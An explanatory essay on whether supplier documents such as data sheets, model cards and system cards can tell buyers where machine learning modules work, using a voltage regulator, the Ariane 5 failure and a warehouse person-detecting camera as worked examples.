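# Buying machine learning modules off the shelf: can a data sheet say where they work?

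## How engineers choose bought parts from data sheets

An off-the-shelf module is a component that its maker sells to many buyers and did not develop for any one buyer's system. Engineers often call such parts COTS, for "commercial off-the-shelf". Voltage regulators, pressure sensors and software libraries are sold this way, and so are modules whose behaviour comes from machine learning, such as a camera that detects people, a program that scores hospital patients for risk, or a general-purpose language model that customers reach over a network. The supplier makes the module and provides it with a data sheet, which states what the module does, its limits and the conditions under which the figures hold. The buyer builds the module into a larger system and is responsible for that system.

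A competent designer can tell whether most simple electronic parts will work in a given machine by reading the data sheet and doing some arithmetic. It is much less clear whether this method works for a module that learned its behaviour from data. That depends on why it works for ordinary parts.

### Why engineers buy parts, and how they pick one

US federal purchasing rules define a commercial off-the-shelf (COTS) item as a commercial product that sells in substantial quantities on the open market and that the seller offers to the government without modification. The Defense Contract Management Agency's briefing *Commercial Product and Service Definition* reproduces the wording. Because an unmodified part is the same one other customers bought, their experience with it is evidence for the next customer too.

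Cost and speed are the usual reasons to buy. British defence guidance from the Safety and Reliability Society (SaRS) lists lower acquisition costs and shorter timescales as the chief objectives, since an off-the-shelf part needs little or no further development. Sometimes the bought part is also better. According to a NASA paper, military-qualified parts are several generations behind the high-performance parts that new spacecraft need, because most suppliers concentrate on commercial products. Large production volumes also help quality. NASA (2022) advises its projects to take advantage of automated mass production and the "zero defects" practices of leading manufacturers, but cautions that manufacturers differ.

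In exchange the buyer gives up control. The supplier fixed the specification before this buyer came along, and may withdraw the part later.

An engineer choosing a part starts with a need, such as a steady 5 volts at half an ampere from a 12-volt supply, inside a closed box that gets warm. Searching a catalogue by the main figures narrows the choice to a few candidates. Before ordering a sample, the engineer reads each data sheet to check whether the supplier guarantees the figures under every condition in the box, and whether the guaranteed figures are good enough for the rest of the circuit.

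### What a data sheet contains

The LM7805 is a linear regulator, a chip that converts a higher voltage to a fixed 5 volts and gives off the excess energy as heat. Its data sheet, Texas Instruments' *LM340, LM340A and LM7805 Family Wide VIN 1.5-A Fixed Voltage Regulators* (2000, revised 2016), uses the same layout as most electronic data sheets.

The absolute maximum ratings, listed near the front, are 35 volts at the input and 150 °C at the junction, the working silicon inside the package. Exceeding them may permanently damage the part. Texas Instruments calls them "stress ratings only", and a part can survive a condition without working properly in it. An input of 34 volts should not damage the chip, but the main guarantee on its output voltage covers inputs from 7.5 to 20 volts.

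The data sheet lists recommended operating conditions separately. For this family, the only one is an ambient temperature from 0 to 125 °C. That range is misleading without the heat calculation further on. A chip in air at 125 °C could carry practically no load, because any further warming would take its junction above 125 °C, the limit up to which the main electrical figures hold.

Most of the numbers are in a table of electrical characteristics, with columns for minimum, typical and maximum values. With the junction at 25 °C and a load between 5 milliamperes and 1 ampere, the LM7805's output is at least 4.8 volts, typically 5 and at most 5.2. Over the wider range (junction from 0 to 125 °C, input from 7.5 to 20 volts, no more than 15 watts of heat), the limits are 4.75 and 5.25 volts, and the typical column is empty. Careful designers work from the minimum and maximum values, because a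 part can perform much worse than its typical value. For example, ripple rejection, which measures how well the regulator suppresses unevenness in its supply, is typically 80 decibels at 25 °C, but the guaranteed minimum is only 62. A designer who relied on the typical value could find about eight times as much ripple in the output as planned.

The data sheet also lists the test conditions for each figure. Texas Instruments measured these characteristics with a small capacitor on the input and another on the output. It took most of the measurements in pulses of at most 10 milliseconds, with the part on no more than 5 percent of the time. The chip hardly warms up in such a test, but it does in a real product, and the company tells designers to account for that heating separately.

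Derating curves are graphs of how much power a part may turn into heat at each ambient temperature. One such curve is for a flat package soldered to the circuit board. Its thermal resistance is 35 °C per watt, so each watt of heat raises the junction another 35 °C above the surrounding air. With a junction limit of 125 °C, the part may turn about 2.9 watts into heat when the air is at 25 °C, half that at 75 °C, and none at 125 °C.

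### Finding a limit without a test

The curves come from a formula that Texas Instruments prints in a footnote:

PDmax = (TJmax − TA) / θJA

PDmax is the most heat the part may give off, TJmax is the maximum junction temperature, TA is the ambient temperature, and θJA is the thermal resistance from junction to air. Solving the formula for TA gives the highest ambient temperature at which a particular design will work.

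With the 12-volt supply and the half-ampere load, the regulator drops 12 − 5 = 7 volts while carrying 0.5 ampere, which produces 3.5 watts of heat. (This leaves out the chip's own consumption, which adds at most about a tenth of a watt.) If the designer uses the upright TO-220 package, whose thermal resistance from junction to case is 4 °C per watt, and screws it to a heat sink of 21 °C per watt, the total is 25 °C per watt. The junction then runs 3.5 × 25 = 87.5 °C hotter than the air, so with a junction limit of 125 °C, the air can be at most 37.5 °C.

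So this design will work on an office desk but fail in a closed cabinet in summer, and the designer can work that out without switching anything on. If the cabinet reaches 50 °C, the same formula shows that the total resistance must fall to 75 / 3.5, or about 21.4 °C per watt, which requires a heat sink of roughly 17 °C per watt. Alternatively, the designer could feed the regulator from 9 volts, which cuts the heat to 2 watts and raises the permissible ambient temperature to 75 °C.

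The answer is only as good as the thermal resistance that goes into it, and that depends heavily on how the buyer mounts the part. Here is the same 3.5-watt load with other mountings from the data sheet:

| Mounting | Thermal resistance (°C per watt) | Junction rise at 3.5 W (°C) | Highest ambient (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TO-220, no heat sink | 54 | 189 | −64 |
| Flat package, 0.5 square inch of copper | 50 | 175 | −50 |
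| Flat package, 1 square inch of copper | 37 | 129.5 | −4.5 |
| Flat package, 1.6 square inches or more | 32 | 112 | 13 |
| TO-220 with the heat sink above | 25 | 87.5 | 37.5 |

Even a good data sheet can mislead its reader about thermal resistance. For the TO-220 package, Texas Instruments gives 54 °C per watt in a footnote but 23.9 in the main thermal table. Thermal resistance varies with the test set-up, so both figures may be sound. But a designer who used 23.9 and left out the heat sink would expect the part to work in air at 41 °C, when by the footnote's figure it would overheat at any normal room temperature. The company states that customers are responsible for deciding whether a component suits their purpose, and that they should test their own designs. Such a test checks a prediction, because the designer already knows roughly where the limit lies.

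### Why the calculation works

The operating domain of a module is the set of conditions under which it actually meets its stated performance. The use domain is the set of conditions in which the buyer will run it, together with how often each occurs. The designer compared the two and found that the use domain fits inside the operating domain as long as the air stays below 37.5 °C. The comparison was simple because the regulator has several properties that are easy to take for granted.

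Whether a voltage regulator will work depends mostly on input voltage, load current, air temperature and copper area, all of which the buyer can measure with a meter, a thermometer and a ruler. Less obvious requirements can be measured too. For example, a regulator more than six inches from the supply's filter capacitors needs its own input capacitor. This is an assumption of use, a condition that the supplier takes for granted and the buyer must confirm. The buyer can do so in a few seconds by measuring the distance.

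Physical laws let engineers use a supplier's measurements to predict how a part will behave under untested conditions. Texas Instruments surely never ran this regulator at 12 volts and half an ampere on a 21-degree heat sink in air at 37.5 °C, and it didn't need to. Heat flow is very nearly proportional to the temperature difference, so a single measured thermal resistance covers every combination of load and ambient temperature. More heat always makes the junction hotter, so a design that doesn't overheat at the hottest point of its range won't overheat at the cooler ones.

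A third requirement is that units behave alike, since the buyer will install a different unit from the ones the supplier measured. NASA's criteria for an "established" commercial part require that the manufacturing process has been stable for at least a year and that more than a million parts have been sold under the same data sheet. The manufacturer tests every unit electrically before shipping, at least at typical operating conditions. Before mass production, it must also have measured parts from several production lots over all the operating conditions in the data sheet. It can then set the limits of the quick factory test so that a unit that passes at typical conditions will also meet its data sheet figures at the extremes.

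The guarantee also does not depend on the buyer's mix of conditions. The bounds of 4.75 and 5.25 volts hold at every point of the stated range, so a customer who runs the part at 8 volts all year gets the same guarantee as one who runs it at 19. Because the figures are bounds rather than averages over customers, the supplier does not need to know how often each condition occurs.

Not every bought part has all these properties. Complex chips have far more internal states than anyone can test. For parts with a safety function, suppliers add a safety manual listing further conditions the buyer must meet. Ordinary software can lack some of these properties altogether.

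### Ariane 5 flight 501

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence. An inquiry chaired by the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions traced the loss to the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's attitude and movement for the main computer (Lions, 1996, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*). Engineers had carried this system over from Ariane 4 almost unchanged.

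Part of the unit's software aligned its sensors before launch. It kept running for about 40 seconds into the flight, although it had no purpose after launch. On earlier Ariane models, this let the crew restart a countdown after a late hold without repeating the alignment, which takes 45 minutes or more. They used the feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 prepared for launch differently and did not need it, but the engineers kept it for commonality with earlier models.

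During those 40 seconds the software calculated a value related to the rocket's horizontal velocity and converted it from a 64-bit number to a signed 16-bit whole number, which can go no higher than 32,767. On Ariane 4 the value never came near that limit, but Ariane 5 picked up horizontal velocity five times faster, and about 37 seconds into the flight sequence the value exceeded it. The programmers had known that such conversions could fail for seven variables. They protected four and left three unprotected to save computing time, because they reasoned, correctly for Ariane 4, that these three were physically limited or had a large margin.

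The specification required the unit to shut down its processor after any such error. The backup unit could not take over because it ran the same software on the same data and had stopped about 0.05 seconds earlier. The main computer then read the failed unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swung the nozzles to full deflection to correct a deviation that had not happened.

Two properties that help the buyer of a regulator did not help here. When identical units fail at random, one can take over from the other, but these two failed together because they were identical. The second property is that a regulator warms gradually as its load rises. No physical law links the tested values of a number conversion to the untested ones in this way. The conversion works perfectly at 32,767 and fails at 32,768, so years of good service on Ariane 4 did not show how close the limit was on another rocket.

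A proper data sheet could still have saved the flight. The unit's specification listed no operational restrictions, and the project partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of it. Lions and the board concluded that a "declaration of limitation" would have exposed the mismatch. It could have been one line giving the highest horizontal velocity that the unit tolerates in its first 40 seconds of flight. An engineer would only have had to compare that limit with the velocity in the planned trajectory. The board's conclusion has good support, because when investigators ran the unit's software against the real trajectory in a simulation, it failed step by step as it had in flight. The team could have run the same test before launch, but it had left the real units out of the full-system simulations, partly because the units counted as already qualified.

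The board recommended that engineers identify every implicit assumption in the flight software, check it against the restrictions on each item of equipment, and include trajectory data in specifications and test requirements. In *Ariane 501* (1996), the European Space Agency undertook to improve the exchange of information between equipment makers, who know how each unit behaves normally and in failure, and system designers, who know how they will use it in flight. The buyer and supplier of any part need the same exchange. It would have been enough for Ariane 5, because the assumption that failed concerned one quantity with a definite limit that someone could write down.

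### Modules that learn from data

In machine learning, programmers write a procedure that derives rules from examples instead of writing the rules themselves. To build a camera module that reports people near a machine, for example, developers collect a large number of pictures, called the training data, and people mark where a person stands in each one. These marks are called labels. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes how an algorithm then adjusts the model's numerical parameters, of which there may be millions or billions, to reduce a score that measures its errors on the training data. General-purpose language models mostly learn without labels at first, by predicting the next word of a text, and are then trained again for particular tasks. An ML module is a bought component in which a trained model performs the main function. The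 module also processes the model's inputs and outputs.

Developers measure a model's error rates on a test set, which consists of examples they kept out of the training. For a detector, the most important is usually the miss rate, the share of cases in which it fails to report something that is present. If 1,000 test pictures show a person and the module misses the person in 30 of them, its miss rate is 3 percent. The false alarm rate measures the opposite mistake, reporting a person where there is none. Developers can usually lower one rate by making the detector more or less sensitive, but this raises the other.

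Machine learning models normally have error rates of a few percent. The National Academies rate 5 percent as excellent on ImageNet, a well-known collection of pictures for testing image recognition. They contrast this with the failure rates below one in a billion expected of critical subsystems under safety standards. The two figures are not quite comparable, since the first counts errors per picture and the second usually counts dangerous failures per hour of operation. The gap is still enormous, and the National Academies consider it essentially impossible to close by statistical learning alone.

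An error rate also depends on the mix of conditions in the test set. Suppose that 950 of those 1,000 pictures show daylight scenes and 50 show night scenes, and that the detector misses 19 people by day and 11 by night. Its miss rate is 2 percent in daylight and 22 percent at night, but the overall rate is only 3 percent because nearly all the pictures show daylight. A buyer whose warehouse operates in the dark half the time would see a miss rate of about 12 percent.

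Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train and test a model and the data it receives in use. The National Academies distinguish three causes. The training data may have covered some conditions poorly, as when a model trained to recognize stop signs in clear weather is used in much harsher conditions. The developers may have trained the model on simulated scenes that differ from real ones. Or the same cases may occur in different proportions, as in the warehouse. Learning algorithms tend to trade more errors on rare cases for fewer on common ones, so the error rate rises when the rare cases become common. The committee reports that this is a frequent problem with medical imaging systems trained on a university hospital's patients and then used in a hospital that treats mainly veterans or people from rural areas.

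A learned component also differs from the regulator and the rocket's inertial unit in how it is specified. Engineers can normally check a component against a written description of what it should do, but the same committee observes that "the specification for each learning component is a set of training examples". A supplier can still write a data sheet for such a module and print a miss rate in it. The buyer needs to know whether that data sheet can describe the operating domain well enough to compare it with a warehouse or a hospital ward, as the designer compared the regulator with a warm cabinet. If it cannot, the buyer needs to know what to find out by other means.

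## Describing the conditions in which the module will be used

A buyer of an ML module begins by writing down the use domain. The Ariane 5 partners skipped this step when they left the trajectory out of the specification. One line was enough for the voltage regulator, but a camera that has to find people needs a longer description. Engineers who work on cars and aircraft have developed most of the method for writing one.

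### The operational design domain

Car engineers use an operational design domain (ODD) to state where an automated car may drive itself. An ODD is a written list of the conditions for which they designed the system. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) quotes a definition that covers the surroundings, the region, the time of day and the presence or absence of certain kinds of traffic and road. A simple driving feature might have an ODD of motorways in daylight without snow. The operating domain, where the feature actually performs as stated, can be smaller than the ODD its designers intended.

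Aircraft engineers have also always recorded operating conditions, but the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) considers the usual practice too informal for machine learning. Its *Concept Paper* of March 2024 calls for one description of the conditions for the whole system and a more detailed one for the part that contains the trained model, because developers use the detailed description to select training data. In the car industry, "ODD" usually means the description for the whole vehicle. EASA uses it for the ML part and calls the system's description the "operational domain", which is easy to confuse with the operating domain. "System ODD" and "module ODD" are clearer names for the two descriptions.

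*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) explains how to write such a list so that it can guide the choice of data. The engineer first chooses parameters that describe the environment, such as air temperature or brightness, the system's operation, such as altitude and speed, and the system's health, such as whether it must keep working after a sensor fails. The engineer then gives each parameter a range and, where relevant, a distribution, meaning how often each value occurs. The paper's concepts contribute to ED-324, a standard for AI in aircraft that EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still lists as under development.

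Their example is a module that works during takeoff. The system ODD is the aircraft's flight envelope, the permitted combinations of altitude and speed. The module ODD is the part of that envelope used for takeoff, with speeds up to Mach 0.4 (four tenths of the speed of sound) and altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above. They suppose there are too few recordings of takeoffs below sea level to train a model, so the model inside the module gets a smaller ODD that starts at 0 feet. The module has to handle takeoffs below sea level in some other way. They also point out that heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 at takeoff, so an operator who flies them would often go beyond the written conditions.

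### From an aircraft to the network inside it

*Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) follows the whole path from system to module for a collision avoidance system. The team, mostly at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), used a program that warns pilots when another aircraft is on a collision course and advises them how to evade it. The established system looks up its advice in precalculated tables, which are hard to fit on current aircraft hardware. The program compresses these tables into neural networks, some for advice on climbing or descending and others for advice on turning.

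The team first described how pilots would use the system, then used that description to derive the system's operational design domain (ODD), a table that marks each condition "include" or "exclude". The table includes altitudes from 10,000 to 66,000 feet and speeds up to 600 knots, and excludes adverse weather. The team then divided the system into functions and found that only the choice of advice involves machine learning.

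For each row, the engineers asked whether it affects the network's task. They removed latitude and longitude because the vertical network gives the same advice anywhere on Earth, and kept flight rules because they influence how aircraft behave. They then converted the remaining rows into quantities the network takes as input. For example, the network uses the difference in altitude between two aircraft, not their absolute altitudes. If each aircraft climbs or descends at up to 5,000 feet per minute, the difference can reach 10,000 feet over the network's 60-second look-ahead, and this is the range in the module ODD. Finally, the engineers added sensor errors and the pilot's reaction time to the table, along with two columns for each parameter's distribution and the sensor that supplies it.

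The finished table for the horizontal network has 18 rows. In a research project for EASA, a consortium of Airbus Protect, LNE and Numalis had described the same use with six quantities: a time, a distance, two speeds and two angles. Its list does not mention the type of aircraft, so helicopters could enter the training data unnoticed. It also omits how fast an aircraft can turn, which can change which advice is best.

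The longer list still has weaknesses. The distribution column is empty except where a value is constant, because the distributions depend on data that the team had not yet collected. The table also follows earlier research in giving the pilot's reaction time as 0 seconds, which, read literally, excludes every human pilot.

A buyer can follow the same steps, but can only compare the resulting list of conditions with the supplier's. The DLR team could pass its module ODD to whoever trains the network, whereas the supplier of an off-the-shelf module has already trained its model.

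### A warehouse vehicle with a bought camera

Suppose a company builds a driverless pallet truck for a warehouse that operates day and night, and buys a camera module that reports people in the truck's path. The truck travels at up to 2 metres per second and needs about 3 metres to stop. The system ODD includes the weight of the load, the slope of the ramps and the radio coverage. These affect braking and navigation but barely change the camera's images, so the company leaves them out of the list of conditions for the camera.

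The buyer counts encounters, each of which begins when a person comes into view in the truck's path and within 12 metres of it. There are about 200 a day. The figures below are invented for the example. A real buyer would get them from a light meter, shift rosters and some weeks of recordings.

| Parameter | How the buyer states it | Range, and share of encounters |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Lux at the person, with a light meter | 100–500 lux: 80%; 10–100 lux: 17%; 1–10 lux: 3% |
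| Distance | Metres from the camera when the person comes into view | 6–12 m: 60%; 3–6 m: 30%; under 3 m: 10% |
| Posture | In words, with sample photographs | Standing or walking: about 90%; bending, crouching or kneeling: about 10%; lying: 0.01% |
| Clothing | In words, with sample photographs | High-visibility vest: 85%; light clothes, no vest: 10%; dark clothes, no vest: 5% |
| Occlusion | Share of the body hidden by racks or goods | Under 25%: 75%; 25–60%: 20%; 60–90%: 5% |
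| Camera height | Metres above the floor | 0.6 m: always |
| Lens dirt | Contrast lost in a picture of a test card | Under 5%: 90%; 5–20%: 9%; 20–40%: 1% |
| Floor reflections | In words, with sample photographs | Dry and matt: 70%; dry and polished: 25%; wet: 5% |

Research on similar settings supports several of these rows. Écorchard, Košnar and Přeučil (2020), in *Wearable Camera-Based Human Absolute Localization in Large Warehouses*, describe automated warehouses as dim places that change constantly. Camera height may be the row in which this buyer differs most from the supplier's other customers. *Towards Safer Cities* (2026) warns that software trained on passenger-car data can work less well on recordings from other viewpoints. *Person Detection and Tracking from an Overhead Crane LiDAR* (2026) found no readily usable public recordings from above, so new ones were made and labelled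 for its laser-based detector. It also reports the detector's performance separately for each band of distance, as this buyer needs.

The shares refer to encounters rather than hours, which makes a large difference. The lights in this warehouse are dimmed for half of each day, but few people work then, so only 20 percent of encounters take place below 100 lux. The detector from the earlier example missed 2 percent of people in daylight and 22 percent at night. If the same rates hold for bright and dim light here, its miss rate is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 22 = 6 percent when weighted by encounters, compared with 12 percent when weighted by hours.

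### Words, numbers and the width of a band

A condition stated as a number is easier to check than one described in words. One engineer may use "dim" to mean 100 lux and another to mean 10 lux, and *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025), a framework for farm machinery, warns against such "fuzzy" boundaries. Posture has no convenient unit, but a few photographs of each posture will settle most disputes about what counts as crouching.

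A number can still be the wrong one. The buyer thinks in metres, but the model receives pixels. For a simple camera, a person's height in the picture is approximately

h = f × H / d

where h is the height in pixels, f the focal length expressed in pixels, H the person's real height and d the distance. With a focal length of 800 pixels, someone 1.8 metres tall covers 480 pixels at 3 metres and 120 at 12 metres. A person crouching at 0.9 metres covers 60 pixels at 12 metres, and someone lying across the aisle, 0.3 metres high, covers 20. If the supplier's data sheet gives a minimum height of 50 pixels, the buyer can see at once that a person lying on the floor falls below it at any distance over 4.8 metres. This is the same conversion that the DLR team made from altitude to difference in altitude. It does not always work so neatly. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical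 Machine Learning* (2026) observes that the boundaries engineers draw for a system do not always line up with the boundaries in the data that affect the model.

Wiesbrock's rule is to split each range until the failure rate is likely to be the same for all cases within a band. If the camera finds people equally well at 150 and 450 lux, one band is enough for both. But the buyer doesn't know the failure rates yet, and Wiesbrock concedes that hardly anyone can carry out the division systematically with realistic resources. The buyer therefore bases the first version on physical reasoning, such as the pixel calculation, and splits a band later if tests give mixed results within it. Finer bands also increase the number of combinations. The table has only three bands in most rows, yet it already produces 2,187 combinations, far more than a buyer could test one by one.

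Werner and colleagues point out that no sensor directly measures certain parameters, such as the weather visible in a picture, but that these still belong in the ODD and in the collected data. People can label them afterwards in recordings. Software may be able to help. *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (2026) uses models that connect pictures with text to recognize listed conditions in driving scenes. In a warehouse, it is often simpler to limit how much conditions vary, because the buyer controls the building. If staff clean the lens at the start of every shift and nobody may enter the aisles without a vest, the buyer has less to measure, although somebody must check that people follow these rules.

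Rare conditions are hard to measure from recordings. If 0.01 percent of the truck's 200 encounters a day are with a person lying on the floor, one occurs about every 50 days, and a month of recordings would more likely than not contain none. The buyer has to estimate the share from accident records and staff experience, and the estimate may well be wrong by a factor of ten.

### Sorting the inputs

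Once there is a list, Kaakai and colleagues sort everything the module may receive by its position relative to the listed ranges. Their categories apply to the warehouse as well:

| Category | Definition | Warehouse example |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Inside all the ranges and correct | A standing person in a vest at 5 m, in 300 lux |
| Edge case | Exactly one parameter at the limit of its range | The same person at 12 m |
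| Feasible corner case | Several parameters at their limits together, in a combination that belongs to the intended use | A person at 12 m who is 90% hidden |
| Infeasible corner case | Several parameters at their limits, in a combination that does not belong to it | A person at 12 m in 1 lux, if the only places that dark are storerooms 5 m deep |
| Outlier | Outside the ODD | A person in 2,000 lux of sunlight at an open loading door |
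| Inlier | Inside the ranges only because of an error in the data | A person at 50 m whom a slipped decimal point puts at 5 m |
| Novelty | Inside every listed range, but outside the ODD if the list had included another parameter | A person under flickering lamps, in 60 lux |

(The paper's formal definition of a corner case requires "at least one" parameter at its limit. Its worked example uses two or more, which is what separates corner cases from edge cases.)

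An input is out of domain for a part of the system if it lies outside that part's ODD, so the same input can be acceptable to the module and out of domain for its model. In the aviation example, a takeoff at Mach 0.4 from 1,300 feet below sea level is a feasible corner case for the module but an outlier for its model. The module must detect this input and pass it to another function. A camera module could handle darkness similarly, by reporting that the image is too dark to use rather than that the aisle is empty.

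Measuring the listed parameters can reveal outliers but not novelty data. In the takeoff example, the list contains only altitude and Mach number. The speed of sound rises with air temperature, so the same airspeed gives a lower Mach number on a hot day. The model then receives an ordinary pair of values and gives an answer that suits other conditions. Kaakai and colleagues note that a system may be unable to detect such cases in operation, since engineers who could detect them would have listed the relevant parameter.

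### How lists go wrong

The flickering lamps show how a missing parameter could affect the warehouse. Many LED lamps are dimmed by switching them on and off very rapidly. A light meter averages over the flicker and shows 60 lux, well within the range, while a camera with a short exposure records dark stripes across the picture. Werner and colleagues adopt a tabular convention in which any condition not listed is assumed to have no effect on the system, and they add that engineers must check this assumption. Leaving a condition off the list therefore amounts to claiming that it makes no difference, even though the person who wrote the list often never thought of it.

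Catalogues can remind engineers of conditions they might otherwise miss. Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae (2019), in *Engineering problems in machine learning systems*, mention CV-HAZOP, a catalogue for computer vision with 1,469 entries. However, no catalogue can guarantee a complete list. Engineers mostly use machine learning where they cannot specify the conditions in full, as *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* notes, so the lack of a complete list is partly why they wanted a learned module.

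Other lists have the right parameters and ranges but no frequencies. An error rate depends on how often each kind of case occurs, so two testers can both cover the full range, make no mistakes and still get different results. In Wiesbrock's example of a program that tells cats from dogs, one tester measures 94 percent accuracy and the other 86 percent. A buyer who sends the supplier only the ranges can get back either number.

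Frequencies can mislead, because a good average can hide a group for which the module fails. In another of Wiesbrock's hypothetical cases, a detector is required to miss no more than one person in 100 million. It misses one in 10 billion people with light skin and two in 100 million with dark skin. If the groups are equally large, the average just about meets the requirement, although the detector fails it for half the population. The warehouse table has no row for skin colour, so the buyer should add one, and should set a requirement for each condition as well as for the total. Kuwajima and colleagues at the car-parts maker DENSO sketch such a specification. It gives a share for each combination of weather and time of day (40 percent fine days, 30 percent fine nights, 20 percent rainy days and 10 percent rainy nights) and a required performance for each.

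Their table gives shares for combinations of conditions, whereas the warehouse table gives a share for each condition separately. Multiplying those shares gives the share of a combination only if the conditions are independent. Dim light accounts for 20 percent of encounters and wet floors for 5 percent, so a buyer who multiplies them expects both in 1 percent of encounters. But if the cleaners mop only at night, when the lights are dimmed, every encounter on a wet floor takes place in dim light, and the true share is 5 percent. If the camera misses 30 percent of people in that combination and 2 percent otherwise, its overall miss rate is 3.4 percent instead of the 2.3 percent the buyer calculated.

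With two rows, the buyer can correct the combined shares by hand: 5 percent dim and wet, 15 percent dim and dry, 80 percent bright and dry, and nothing bright and wet. For larger tables, Wiesbrock proposes that engineers state only the share of each band and the rules that connect the rows. Software then calculates a share for each combination, preserving each row's totals and following the rules as closely as possible. A rule can be strict, such as no snow in warm weather, or loose, such as temperatures that tend to rise towards midday, with a setting for how much scatter to allow. The DLR framework's plain tables cannot express such connections, as its paper acknowledges.

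People still have to know the rules, and Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, consider some connections almost impossible to define in advance. They derive the ODD from recordings instead. Each recorded condition becomes the centre of a bell-shaped function, αi, which equals 1 at that point and falls towards 0 further away. The functions combine into a single score for any new condition x:

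α(x) = 1 − (1 − α1(x)) × (1 − α2(x)) × … × (1 − αN(x))

A condition counts as inside the ODD if its score reaches a threshold, which the engineers set using recordings they held back. In the warehouse, recordings of wet floors would all come from dim light, so a wet floor in bright light would score low even though nobody wrote a rule about cleaners. The method merges repeated records and ignores their number when drawing the boundary, so the buyer still has to count how often each condition occurs. It would also treat a person lying on the floor as outside the ODD if nobody lay there during the weeks of recording, but the truck must handle that case.

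## Reading the documents that come with an ML module

After writing down the use domain, the warehouse buyer asks suppliers for their documents, which vary with the product. The maker of a finished camera sends a flyer or a short specification sheet. A company that publishes a trained model without a camera provides a model card, a web page with more or less standard headings. A general-purpose model accessed over a network usually comes with a system card, which can run to more than a hundred pages. The buyer hopes that, like the regulator's data sheet, these documents give figures and the conditions under which they hold.

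### Documents modelled on the data sheet

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2020; first circulated in 2018) proposes that dataset creators supply something like the data sheet that comes with an electronic component. It provides a questionnaire for them to fill in, with questions about why they made the dataset, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, what others should use it for, and who distributes and maintains it. The wording discourages yes-or-no answers. Gebru and colleagues do not want software to fill in the form, because one of its purposes is to make the creators think. They add that a datasheet does not prove what a dataset contains.

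A datasheet for a dataset is less like a component's data sheet than its name suggests. A regulator's data sheet describes the part the customer buys and guarantees minimum and maximum values for it, whereas a dataset's datasheet describes data from which somebody may later build a module. A buyer can still learn of limitations from it, for instance that the training pictures show nobody lying on the floor.

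Margaret Mitchell and colleagues at Google came closer to the product in 2019 with model cards, which describe a trained model's purpose, tests and limitations. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) recount in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* that members of that team later moved to Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models for others to download, and that the site adopted the format. IBM researchers proposed FactSheets for AI services at about the same time as model cards. They borrowed from the supplier's declaration of conformity, in which a manufacturer declares that a product meets a particular standard. A FactSheet covers the whole service the customer receives, which may combine several models. But a declaration of conformity requires a standard, and hardly any existed for AI services then.

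### What suppliers of person detectors publish

Several companies already sell cameras that warn forklift drivers about people nearby. The specification sheet from GemOne (2025) lists a 130-degree view, a housing rated against dust and high-pressure water, an operating temperature of −20 to 60 °C and a detection range of 25 feet (7.6 metres). An engineer can use the temperature range just as with the regulator. The sheet also advertises a night vision mode, but describes it as being for recording in dim light. A camera can record a usable picture in which its model fails to find the person.

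Hyster (2025) says in its flyer that its Pedestrian Awareness Camera may fail to recognize people who are squatting, running, holding an object, standing by a wall, partly hidden or blending into the background, and people shorter than 150 or taller than 190 centimetres. Its range is up to 16 feet, "depending on application conditions". The flyer from the sister brand Yale (2025) gives the range as 5 metres and recommends travelling at 8 km/h or less.

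That is enough to rule out this camera as the only protection on the driverless truck. In the warehouse, 60 percent of encounters begin more than 6 metres away, beyond the camera's 5-metre range. The truck needs 3 metres to stop, which leaves 2 metres, or one second, to detect a person who is standing still. In a quarter of encounters, racks or goods hide at least 25 percent of the person's body, and in many of the others the person will be carrying something. None of this counts against the product, because Hyster sells the camera as an aid for drivers. The buyer found the mismatch by reading the documents, as the designer did with the regulator in a hot cabinet.

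Accepting a camera based on such a list is much harder. The flyer's warning that recognition "may not always be possible" would be true whether the camera missed one squatting person in a thousand or one in two. Automated Warehouse's *Hyster releases pedestrian awareness camera for lift trucks* reports that the company says it used extensive photographs from worksites. This is encouraging, but a buyer would need to know how those worksites were lit and what people there wore.

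NVIDIA's *PeopleNet* is a trained model for customers who supply their own camera. Its card lists smart spaces, retail and industry as fields of application, and warns against low light, low contrast and very small or very large objects. It also has a "Yes" in the row for whether the model meets NVIDIA's prescribed standards, but that means little to a buyer who doesn't know the standards.

The account of the training data is more useful. NVIDIA trained version 2.6 on more than 7.6 million pictures. About half came from indoor offices, typically with the camera about 3 metres up and tilted at 45 degrees, to suit convenience stores, but the warehouse camera will sit only 0.6 metres above the floor. For another version, NVIDIA took about two thirds of the pictures from a horizontal viewpoint, typically 0.6 to 1.5 metres up, and added about 45,000 from a robot's point of view. The buyer should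 try that version first. Similar training pictures make good performance more likely, but they don't put an upper limit on the miss rate.

*Peoplenet accuracy based on person size in a given image*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, gives a figure for "very small". NVIDIA trained the model on objects larger than 10 by 10 pixels. With the focal length of 800 pixels used earlier, a person lying across the aisle 12 metres away is 20 pixels high, which is above the limit as long as the software doesn't shrink the picture before passing it to the model. The thread also quotes a rule that the model may miss a person whose head or shoulders are out of sight unless more than 60 percent of the body is visible. The buyer can compare both statements with the use domain, but finding them takes some searching.

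### System cards for general-purpose models

Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic publish system cards with their major models. A system card is mainly an account of the developer's own safety work. It typically reports results on capability tests, how the model responds to harmful requests, what safeguards are in place and why the developer considered the model safe to release. A hospital that wants to summarize discharge letters will learn that the model is capable and roughly how often it makes things up in certain tests, but it is unlikely to find an error rate for summaries of discharge letters.

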